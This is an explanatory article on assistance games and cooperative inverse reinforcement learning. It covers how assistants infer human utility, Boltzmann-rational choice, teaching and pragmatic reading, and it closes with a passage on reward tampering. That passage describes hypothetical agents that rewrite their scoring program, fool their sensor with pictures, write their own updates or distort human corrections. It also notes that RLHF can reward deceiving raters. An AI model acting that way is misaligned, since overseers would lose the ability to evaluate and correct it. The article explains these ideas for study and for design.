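# Assistance games: how AI assistants infer human utility from human actions, and when they would tamper with the evidence

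## What is an assistance game?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party helping another without knowing exactly what the other wants. It has two players, a person and an AI assistant, who act in the same world and share a single measure of success. Only the person knows that measure, so the assistant must infer it from what the person does while helping. The word "game" comes from game theory, where it means any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of several parties, even if, as here, they do not compete. The best-known form of the model is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2016.

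### The trouble with a goal written down in advance

Designers usually specify an AI system's goal in advance. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of the field: "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". This has worked well in chess, where winning is easy to define. In settings where goals are harder to define, people are bad at saying what they want, and the system pursues the goal it was given, including any mistakes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and a textbook example of a vacuum robot. If the robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The paper also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had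 better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

This differs from an ordinary malfunction, such as a self-driving car failing to see a lorry, which better engineering will help to fix. A recommendation system that fills people's screens with addictive or extremist material is working as designed if its designers told it to maximise engagement. It takes no account of anything they left out of the goal, so it can cause harm without malice. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that progress makes this kind of failure worse, because a stronger optimiser finds more of the gaps between the stated goal and the intended one, and people put stronger systems to more consequential uses.

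In one of Hadfield-Menell's examples, the owner of a coffee-making robot writes down a formula for ranking drinks. The robot buys its beans from black-market growers who wreck the environment, because this frees up money for better brewing equipment and the formula doesn't penalise the damage. The thesis also gives conditions under which this kind of harm must happen. Suppose a person cares about several things that draw on the same limited resources, and that each brings diminishing returns. An optimiser whose formula omits one of these things will keep moving resources from it to the others. Each transfer brings a smaller gain and a larger loss than the last, and the person can end up worse off by an arbitrarily large amount.

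Assistance games build uncertainty about the goal into the machine, rather than the goal itself. The alternative is to write a longer formula for the goal, but Russell sees very little chance of anyone ever writing a complete and correct one for a machine operating in the real world.

### A clerk, an assistant and two medicines

The model rests on a few ideas from decision theory, all of which can be illustrated with a stockroom. A pharmacy keeps two medicines, A and B. A clerk knows from talking to the local doctors which of them patients will need this week, and restocks by typing orders at a terminal. An AI assistant can also place orders, including larger ones than the clerk can. It can read the stock count, but it has not talked to any doctors, and it observes the clerk only through a keystroke log, a file containing what the clerk has typed.

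A state is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the problem requires, such as four boxes of A and three of B on the shelf. An action is something a player can do in a state, such as typing an order for one box of A. A policy is a rule that determines which action a player takes, or with what probability, given what the player has seen so far. For example, the assistant's policy could be to order ten boxes of whatever the clerk ordered last.

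Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person. Papers in this field often call it "reward". In this example, each box of the medicine that patients need is worth 1, and each box of the other medicine is worth −1 because it will expire on the shelf. Ten boxes of A then have a utility of 10 in a week when patients need A, and −10 in a week when they need B.

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing beliefs in the light of evidence. The old probability of each possibility is multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that patients need medicine A or medicine B, and assumes that the clerk types the right medicine 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. An order for A then appears in the log. "Patients need A" gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40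 and "patients need B" gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so after rescaling the probability of A is 80%. A second order for A would raise it to about 94%. These results depend on the clerk's accuracy, which the assistant assumed rather than learned from the log.

### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by a short list of components. H and R stand for human and robot, the usual names for the players in these papers.

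| Ingredient | What it is | In the stockroom |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of states of the world | Every possible stock count |
| Aᴴ | The person's actions | Order one box of A; order one box of B |
| Aᴿ | The assistant's actions | Order ten boxes of A; order ten of B; do nothing |
| T | Transition probabilities: how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions | Every order arrives, so the count rises by what the two have ordered |
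| Θ | The set of possible utility parameters θ | "Patients need A"; "patients need B" |
| U | The shared utility function, which gives a number for a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ | 1 for each box of the needed medicine, −1 for each box of the other |
| P₀ | The prior: the probability of each starting state and each θ | Even odds between A and B |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much a box tomorrow counts for beside a box today |

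The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and each chooses an action. Each then sees what the other did, both receive the utility for that step, and the world moves to a new state. The players may also take turns, as in the stockroom, where the clerk types and then the assistant orders.

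The utility parameter θ represents everything the assistant does not know about the goal. It can be as simple as "A or B" or arbitrarily complex. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest that for a programming assistant, θ could be the set of tests the finished code has to pass. In the building game they study, θ is the plan of a house.

The definition makes two strong assumptions, that the person knows θ and that θ never changes. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, acknowledged in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that these assumptions are in tension. If θ represents what would truly be good for someone over a lifetime, it may well stay constant, but then nobody knows their own θ. If it represents what someone feels like having today, they know it well enough, but it will be different tomorrow. Later variants loosen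 one assumption or the other. Hadfield-Menell described one in which the person starts out knowing as little about θ as the assistant does, like a visitor from a place without tea or coffee, who has to try both before choosing one shows a preference.

The prior matters because it limits what the assistant can learn. If the assistant starts out thinking A is twice as likely as it really is, a few more lines in the log will correct this. But if patients actually need medicine C and Θ doesn't include that possibility, the assistant can't learn it from any number of lines, because Bayesian updating only redistributes probability among the possibilities it started with. Hadfield-Menell thinks missing features of this kind are behind many of the failures AI systems have already had.

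### What counts as a solution

A policy for the person can depend on θ. A policy for the assistant cannot. It can depend only on the history of states and actions. Given one policy for each, written πᴴ and πᴿ, the value of the pair is the total discounted utility that they can expect:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ U(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

E is the average over everything random, including the draw of θ, and the sum is over the steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

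The literature uses two approaches. One is to look for the optimal pair, the πᴴ and πᴿ that together maximize J. The other is to take the person's policy πᴴ as given, including any mistakes, and look for the assistant's best response, the πᴿ that maximizes J for that πᴴ.

In the stockroom, J can be much lower when the assistant best responds to a clerk who makes mistakes than when the pair is optimal. Take a single round with no discounting, in which the clerk orders one box and the assistant then orders ten boxes or none. If the clerk orders the wrong medicine 20% of the time, the assistant's best response is to copy the clerk's choice. The assistant's ten boxes are then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, the clerk's box is worth 0.6, and J is 6.6. If the assistant hadn't seen the clerk's order, ordering either medicine would have been worth 0 on average. In the optimal pair, the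 assistant also copies the clerk, but the clerk always orders the right medicine, so J is 11.

But the two players have to arrive at an optimal pair together. Suppose a clerk always orders the wrong medicine, as a code, and the assistant always orders the opposite of what the clerk typed. That pair scores −1 + 10 = 9, and it is an equilibrium because neither player could do better by changing policy alone. If the same assistant is paired with a clerk who orders plainly, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that finding the optimal pair is not the same as solving the game in practice. The optimal pair is the best the two could do if they could agree on everything before the person learned θ. In an interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that equilibria in these games should be thought about carefully, and saw their main value in identifying the limits on how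 much a person can communicate about a goal. Hadfield-Menell also said that a designer cannot control the human policy, because people's biology, training and upbringing limit what they do.

The best response is usually the more useful notion for someone building an assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues use it. They credit Rohin Shah and co-authors with showing in 2020 that finding a best response amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem for one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. Here the hidden part is θ. To set up this problem, someone must supply the human policy, a model of how people act for each θ, and the best response is only as good as that model.

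### How it differs from reinforcement learning and reward learning

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to get more of it. The reward is both the goal and the feedback. An assistance game removes the feedback. The assistant's policy takes only states and actions as input, so it can't use the utility, even though the papers say that both players "receive" it at each step. The stockroom assistant may order ten boxes of B and never learn whether that was a good idea. Anything it learns about θ comes from what the clerk does next.

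*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a less strict version, a repeated game in which θ can differ from round to round. After each round, the assistant is told the utility of what the two players did, but not the utility any other actions would have produced. This gives the assistant a second source of evidence besides the person's actions, which brings the game somewhat closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

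The more instructive comparison is with reward learning, which fits the goal to data because nobody can write it down. First a program estimates a utility function from human demonstrations, ratings or choices, and then the same program or another one optimises the estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a utility function from someone's behaviour, is a classic method for the first stage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of how companies train chatbots, follows the same two stages, with people's ratings of responses as the data. Laidlaw and colleagues object to RLHF on two grounds. Raters can be fooled, so training towards high ratings can reward deception, and a system trained to produce single answers that people rate highly has little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game the score depends on θ itself and not on anyone's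 opinion of the assistant's work, so fooling the person does not in itself raise the score. It is harder to establish whether a particular assistant, whose model of how people behave may be wrong, has any reason to mislead them.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) contrasts assistance with reward learning, which uses one module to learn what people want and another to act on it. Assistance does both in one module, so the assistant can make plans that depend on what it will learn later. Shah, the paper's first author, explained the argument on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who cannot be reached at the office. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, asks Alice when she comes home, and then adds the filling.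 A system that must finish learning before it starts acting cannot represent that plan.

Suppose the stockroom log has one order for A. The assistant can order ten boxes of A now, for an expected utility of 6, or wait until the clerk has typed two more orders and go with the majority of the three. If the clerk's slips are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and ordering ten boxes of the majority choice has an expected utility of 7.92 before discounting. If utility shrinks by the factor γ with each order the assistant waits for, waiting is better when γ² × 7.92 is more than 6, which means γ is above roughly 0.87. The assistant has to weigh what it may learn against the utility lost by waiting, in one calculation.

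Shah sees two further benefits. First, the assistant asks only what it needs to know. A household robot that must determine θ before doing anything else might ask when you like to have dinner, what colour you would paint the house, and where you would hide if aliens landed, since all of these bear on your utility function. A robot that plans and learns together can tell that aliens are unlikely to land, so it puts off that question unless it becomes relevant. Second, the assistant can learn from people as they go about their business and help them immediately. When it sees someone getting out the ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl, whereas a two-stage system would watch the person make one whole pie before helping with the next.

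Shah acknowledged that the argument concerns agents that are optimal by definition and doesn't address how to build one. The distinction between assistance games and reward learning also isn't always sharp. If all communication has to happen before any action, an assistance game becomes reward learning, so the advantage belongs to assistants that keep communicating with the person while they work. Shah noted that a system trained on human feedback might end up behaving in either way.

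### Where the idea came from

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described most elements of an assistance game in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, two years before CIRL. In their hidden-goal Markov decision process, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as cooking a particular dish or finding a folder on a computer. The person then takes turns acting with an assistant that sees the state of the world and every action but not the goal. The researchers tested the model on people in two game-like environments and on the folder-finding problem, and the assistants substantially reduced the users' work. However, the model treats the person as a fixed policy, part of the environment that the assistant has to predict.

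Hadfield-Menell and colleagues departed from inverse reinforcement learning mainly by making the person a player in the game. A player who shares a goal with a learner has a reason to teach. Someone making coffee alone does it quickly, which teaches a watching robot little. Someone who wants the robot to make the coffee from now on will slow down and show it where the spare beans are. Inverse reinforcement learning cannot account for this teaching because it assumes that people act as they would if no robot existed. It also has a cruder flaw, which the 2016 paper fixes. A robot that infers a person's desire for coffee and adopts it as its own will try to drink the coffee. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the person's utility, and it learns only what that utility consists of.

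Russell, a co-author of the CIRL paper, turned the idea into a proposal for the whole field. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell observes that if we ever managed to specify an objective completely and correctly, no uncertainty would remain, and the standard model, the old way of building machines, would apply as a special case. Hadfield-Menell claims less, describing the assistance game on AXRP as "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. Hadfield-Menell thinks that merely building today's systems as solutions to an assistance game would not do much about the gravest risks, because the methods for tracking uncertainty about goals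 are not yet good enough.

Russell's third principle doesn't specify how information about human behaviour reaches the machine. In the formal definition, the person acts and the assistant observes the action. In the stockroom, the clerk types an order, the terminal records it in a log file, and the assistant reads the file. As long as the log is accurate, the calculations above don't change, and we can write "the clerk ordered A" when we strictly mean "the log contains an order for A". But what the clerk did and what the log contains are still two different facts. The log is a physical part of the pharmacy, as the medicines are, and an assistant with broad access to the pharmacy's computers might be able to act on it too.

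## How does an assistant infer what a person wants from what the person does?

The Bayesian updating that the stockroom assistant applied to the log works in any assistance game. When the person takes action aᴴ in state s, the assistant's new probability for each θ is

P(θ | s, aᴴ) ∝ P(θ) × πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", P(θ) is the old probability, and πᴴ is the human model, which gives the assumed probability of each action for each θ. For the clerk, the human model was a single assumed number, 80% accuracy. A person in a kitchen or at a computer has hundreds of possible actions, some slightly wrong and some disastrous, and nobody can assume a number for each, so researchers usually derive the probabilities from the utilities.

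### Boltzmann-rational choice

The usual formula is

πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ) = exp(β Q(s, aᴴ; θ)) / Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

The value Q of an action is the total utility that someone with parameter θ can expect after taking it. The sum runs over all the actions the person could have taken. The rationality parameter β sets how closely the person's choices follow these values. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person takes the best action more reliably. In between, the person often makes small mistakes but rarely makes ones that lose much utility.

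In the stockroom, the utilities of 1 and −1 per box give a value gap of 2. With β = 1, the clerk orders A with probability e / (e + e⁻¹), or about 0.88, if patients need A, and with probability 0.12 if they need B. If the assistant starts at even odds, one order for A raises its probability that patients need A to about 0.88, and a second raises it to about 0.98. Each order for A multiplies the odds that patients need A by e², or about 7.4, and each order for B divides them by the same factor, so an order for B after an order for A returns the assistant to even odds. The clerk with 80% accuracy has a β of about 0.69.

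The strength of the evidence depends on the gap in value between the two medicines. If the gap were only 0.2, one order for A would raise the probability to just 0.55. The strength also depends on β. The formula uses only the product of β and Q, so a careful clerk with a weak preference and a careless clerk with a strong one can produce the same log. Methods that learn from human choices commonly treat β as fixed, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

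Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from axioms. The main axiom for the choice rule is that the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, regardless of what other actions are available. If better actions must also be more likely, and there are at least three actions, only the exponential form meets these requirements. But the axioms describe how an artificial agent should choose, and Pitis does not offer them as a description of people. They also fail when actions are near-duplicates. Suppose the terminal gets a second key that orders A. The clerk has not changed, but with β = 1 the formula now predicts an order for A 94% of the time when patients need A, up from 88%. One press of either key raises the assistant's probability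 that patients need A to only 0.81. People also depart from the formula in more systematic ways, which can lead an assistant to badly wrong conclusions about what they want.

Under this formula, a person's mistakes help the assistant infer how strongly they prefer one option to another. If a clerk always orders A, the assistant learns that A is better than B but not by how much. If the clerk orders A 88% of the time and the assistant knows that β is 1, it can infer that A's utility is 2 higher than B's. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar contrast when the person is still discovering what they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero, it can learn which action is best by guessing that it is the person's most recent action, but no method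 can guarantee recovering the utilities themselves. If the person instead chooses Boltzmann-rationally using utility estimates that converge to the truth, the observer can recover the utilities, up to a constant, by counting how often the person takes each action.

### Two players as one decision-maker

So far the human model has been fixed, but in an assistance game each player's best policy depends on the other's. The clerk should consider how the assistant will read an order, the assistant should consider that the clerk has done so, and so on. For games in which teammates hold private information, general algorithms for finding the best pair of policies need doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because the only private information is θ, which the person receives once, at the start.

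The proof uses a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a decision rule, which lists one action for every possible θ. The person takes the action listed for their own θ. The coordinator is now the only decision-maker and cannot see part of the state, so the game becomes a POMDP. Each state of the POMDP combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| states. Any pair of policies in the game has a matching policy for the coordinator with the same expected utility, so solving the coordinator's problem yields the optimal pair.

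Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's current probabilities for θ. Once the stockroom assistant has updated on an order, it can forget the order. The endless regress also disappears, but only if the two players can agree on a pair of policies beforehand.

The coordinator still has many actions to choose from. In the stockroom, the clerk has four decision rules (two possible orders for each of two values of θ) and the assistant has three actions, which makes twelve combinations. With ten medicines and ten possible orders, the clerk would have ten billion decision rules.

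### Why a good partner teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then asked whether a person does best by acting as if alone, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes. They studied a game in which the person first acts while the assistant watches, and then the assistant works alone. The assistant will get no more evidence once it works alone, so its best policy from then on is to maximise utility for the average θ under its beliefs.

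In one example, a person and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The assistant then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A person who ignored the assistant would make two of whichever item they preferred, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

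Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. If they do that here, the assistant concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, whose true worth is 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own output is worth 1.00, but the assistant concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in their own output and gains 4.1 in the assistant's. By the same calculation, making one of each is better whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

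This proves that a person can do better by teaching the assistant than by acting as if alone, even when the assistant expects no teaching. But averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds just 0.27 or so to an expected total of 69, because it helps only people who are nearly indifferent.

The gap was clearer in a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then had to navigate from a random square. The grid had three or ten features, such as a region of high utility, and θ gave the weight of each. The robot inferred θ using a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. For each of 500 random values of θ per condition, the experiment compared two kinds of demonstration. An "expert" collected as much utility as possible. A "teacher" gave up some utility to visit features in the proportions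 the robot would expect for that θ. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map, while the teacher visits both good areas.

The robot did better after teaching on all three measures (F > 962, p < 0.0001 for each). The main measure was regret, the utility lost compared with a robot that knew θ from the start. In a follow-up that varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be, regret was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot that assumes its teacher acts randomly learns nothing from the teacher's behaviour, and one that assumes a perfect teacher cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that share the same best path.

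### Do people teach?

No people took part in that experiment, but others have tested whether people teach through their actions. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), first presented in 2016, reports two online experiments with 60 people each. In the second, players crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible utility functions. Half the players simply played the game. The other half knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive a share of that person's winnings. The players who were watched wandered over several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other players. They won about as many points, and a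 standard inverse reinforcement learning program inferred the utilities more accurately from their paths.

Those players had a direct incentive to teach. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) tested whether people would teach without being told to. They had 80 pairs of people play 800 games. In each game, one player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and the other could help or pass. There were 48 possible goals. When the first player's opening move advanced the goal, that move tended to rule out more of the other goals than a randomly chosen useful move would. The helpers passed on more than 40% of their first turns and became more active later, much as an assistant does when waiting for evidence is worth the delay.

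Teaching well also requires knowing what the learner already knows. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied robots that learn from comparisons between two demonstrations. A robot that picks its own comparisons can expect at best to halve the remaining possibilities each time, because it doesn't have the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a comparison that rules out three quarters of them. In simulation, a teacher who knew exactly what the robot had learned needed about half as many rounds. That advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, because they repeated material. Part of the advantage returned when the robot told each teacher whatever would best correct that teacher's beliefs about the robot. In a study with 101 people, such statements improved what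 the robot finally learned.

### Reading actions as lessons

If a person chooses actions to inform an assistant, the assistant can infer more from them. The literature calls such a person pedagogic, and it calls an assistant that interprets actions as chosen to inform pragmatic, a term from linguistics. For example, someone who says "I ate some of the biscuits" usually means not all of them, because a helpful speaker who had eaten them all would have said so. A literal assistant interprets every action as if the person were acting alone.

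*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a cooking example. A person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. Both contain meat and bread, but only the soup contains tomatoes. The robot begins by preparing meat. In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Preparing bread could confuse the robot. Waiting would waste a turn if the person were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that they do not want soup, since otherwise they would have started on the tomatoes.

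The method behind this solution is a Bellman recursion, which works out the value of acting now from the value of what comes next, starting at the last step and moving backwards. Let σ be a plan for the assistant, consisting of its next action aᴿ and a follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each action the person might take. Let V[σ](s, θ) be the expected utility of following σ from state s. Then

Q(s, aᴴ; θ, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V[v(aᴴ)](s′, θ)

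V[σ](s, θ) = U(s; θ) + γ Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | Q) Q(s, aᴴ; θ, σ)

where the first sum runs over next states s′ and the second over the person's actions. The first line gives the value of each action to the person, including what the assistant will do in response. The second turns those values into probabilities, with the Boltzmann formula or any other rule that depends on Q, and averages over them. Teaching needs no separate term. An action that prompts a better follow-up plan gets a higher Q, even if it achieves nothing by itself. The assistant then picks the plan with the highest V on average over its beliefs about θ.

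The recursion also removes the coordinator's worst problem, the search through every decision rule the person might follow. Because the person knows θ, the program can compute the person's choice directly once the assistant's plan is fixed. In the ten-medicine stockroom, it no longer has to search ten billion rules, only the assistant's own actions. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. With three recipes and two ingredients, the older method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while theirs solved a problem with six in a third of a second. These are still toy problems, and tasks of a useful size require approximate methods.

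Pragmatic reading can make a large difference when the person really is teaching. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a similar kitchen with four recipes. They compared pragmatic reading of a person who teaches with standard inverse reinforcement learning, where the person does not teach and the robot does not expect teaching.

| How rational the simulated person is | Correct meal, no teaching | Correct meal, teaching and pragmatic reading |
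|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The benefit is small when the person is very erratic, because their actions then reveal little about what they want. In every row the robot also had a correct model of its partner, which no real robot has. Malik and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs, in which the robot expected a teacher but the person wasn't teaching, or the reverse. Teams in which the simulated person taught made the right meal more than 90% of the time. When the person didn't teach, teams made the right meal about 70% of the time if the person was rational and 40% if not. The robot's expectations made much less difference, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the person's teaching.

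Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of virtual robot. The pragmatic robot was only marginally better overall (p = 0.08) but clearly better in the hardest version, which had five recipes, and 10 of the 12 people preferred it. The participants were mostly young men with technical backgrounds, and the experimenters had told them which robot expected to be taught.

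### When the assistant wrongly expects a lesson

An assistant often can't tell whether someone is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to read a teacher literally or to read lessons into the actions of someone who isn't teaching. In their example, a robot sees a person take the pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who isn't teaching takes either route with equal probability, while a teacher always takes the grass to show this. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, therefore assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being off limits. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain of it. If the grass is allowed and the person wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot is certain of something false, and no later evidence can correct it.

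Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where both players share a payoff, a pragmatic robot paired with a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot paired with a teacher. The proof ranks the four possible pairings in three steps. A pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, so a teacher does at least as well with it as with a literal robot. By definition, a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a person who isn't teaching does. A literal robot is the best response to a person who isn't teaching, so that person does at least as well with it as with a pragmatic robot. This ranks a teacher with a literal robot second and a non-teacher with a pragmatic robot last.

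They then tested robots of both kinds on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. The literal robot inferred the utilities more accurately from people who were just playing, as the theory predicts. But it was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught as the teaching model describes. That model fitted only 70.0% of them better than the literal one did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. The real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

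A human model can predict people's actions better than another and still be worse at identifying θ from them, as in a case Milli and Dragan constructed. The update rule uses only how an action's probability differs across values of θ, and a model can predict most actions well while getting those differences wrong where they matter.

### Settling the goal in one step

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) makes a new case for pragmatic assistants and gives conditions under which their policies are easy to compute. It begins with a weakness of the literal assistant, using an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding one block each to a stack of two. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

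Suppose the person wants the low shape and puts a block at the side. Someone acting alone would always do this for the low shape, but would also do it half the time for the tall one, because the order of its blocks doesn't matter. If the robot's prior probability for the low shape is b, the update rule raises it to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot takes the person to be. With b = 0.2, that is 1/3, so the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts the last block on top. Putting a block on top wouldn't help the person either, because that rules out the low shape, so the person cannot get the low shape whenever b is below 1/3.

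Pragmatic reading avoids this problem. The robot assumes the person is planning around a literal robot that makes occasional mistakes. With b = 0.2 and β = 1, the literal robot would respond to a block at the side by adding another there about 34% of the time. For someone who wants the low shape, with +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one, a block at the side is then worth 0.68 and a block on top is worth −0.24. For someone who wants the tall shape, the figures are 1.32 and 1.76. So a perfectly rational planner puts a block at the side only for the low shape and on top only for the tall one. Because the pragmatic robot assumes the person plans this way, it learns the goal from a single block, whatever its prior.

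Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning solves the whole game exactly if the game is "action-separable". This requires every goal to have its own signalling actions, which are best for that goal and for no other. It also requires that, after the signal, the team can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal all along. The proof is short because no pair of policies can beat a team in which both players know the goal. The paperclip game is not action-separable, since the person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to signal. Neither is any game with more possible goals than the person has distinct actions.

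The Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response algorithm checks the condition and solves the game if it holds. For each action the person could take, it computes what a literal robot would infer and do. It then finds the best actions for each goal, and stops if two goals share a best action or if a signal reduces utility. Otherwise, it returns the actions that signal each goal. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, whereas exact planning over the robot's beliefs is generally intractable.

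The only test is a simulation of the block game. Whatever its starting belief, the pragmatic robot approached certainty in the low shape as the person's rationality rose, while the literal robot's belief stayed under its ceiling. But the person has to be quite rational. With b = 0.2 as before, a block at the side brings the pragmatic robot's probability for the low shape to about 0.71 if the person's β is 5, and only to 0.31 if β is 1, which is too low to change what the robot builds.

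By "corrigible" Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mean that the person can steer the robot to any goal, whatever it believed at the start. They offer this as a reply to Milli and Dragan: even if the pragmatic robot's model of the person is wrong, it responds more to what the person does, and so gives the person more control. The block game shows what that control costs. Suppose one person in five wants the low shape, the robot knows this, and everyone is perfectly rational. The team then builds the right shape this often:

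| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Person teaches | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is what four people in five want, and the fifth has no way to get the other shape. The pragmatic robot can build either shape, but it fails half of the people who want the tall one and don't know that it takes a block at the side to mean the other. Which robot is better depends on whether its users know, or can quickly learn, how it interprets their actions.

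## What is reward tampering, and does an assistance game remove the motive for it?

Reward tampering is interference with the process that evaluates an AI system's performance. In reinforcement learning, sensors gather information about the world, a program called the reward function turns that information into a reward for the agent, and people may correct the program when it rewards the wrong things. A capable agent may find it easier to interfere with this process than to do its task.

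### Two kinds of tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reward function tampering from input tampering. Suppose the pharmacy puts an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in charge of the stockroom in a week when patients need medicine A. A scanner counts the boxes, and a scoring program gives the agent 1 point for each box of A and −1 for each box of B. The agent can earn points by ordering A. It can also tamper with the reward function by rewriting the program to give the maximum score whatever is on the shelf, or tamper with the input by putting pictures of boxes in front of the scanner.

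Reward function tampering also includes interfering with people's corrections to the reward function. Users hope the function will come to match the one they intended, provided certain conditions hold, such as the agent not modifying the code or distorting the feedback that trains the function. The agent tampers if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. In one hypothetical case, an agent that receives updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which always gives the maximum reward.

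Input tampering changes the relation between the world and what the reward function observes in a way users did not intend. Taping a picture over a robot's camera lens is an example. The camera's view also changes whenever the robot turns its head, but users expect that.

Both kinds of tampering differ from exploiting a badly written reward function. The vacuum robot that dumps out its dirt has a working sensor and an untouched reward function, but that function rewards the wrong thing.

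### When tampering is a means to an end

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what in a decision problem, including what the agent chooses and what it is trying to maximise. In the stockroom, three routes lead from the agent's action to its reward:

- action → boxes on the shelf → scanner reading → reward
- action → scoring program → reward
- action → view in front of the scanner → scanner reading → reward

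The pharmacy intends the first route. The second is reward function tampering and the third is input tampering. The agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on one of these routes, so a designer can remove a motive by cutting the route. But the existence of a route shows only that the motive is possible. If the scoring program already gave the maximum reward in every situation, for example, the agent would gain nothing by rewriting it.

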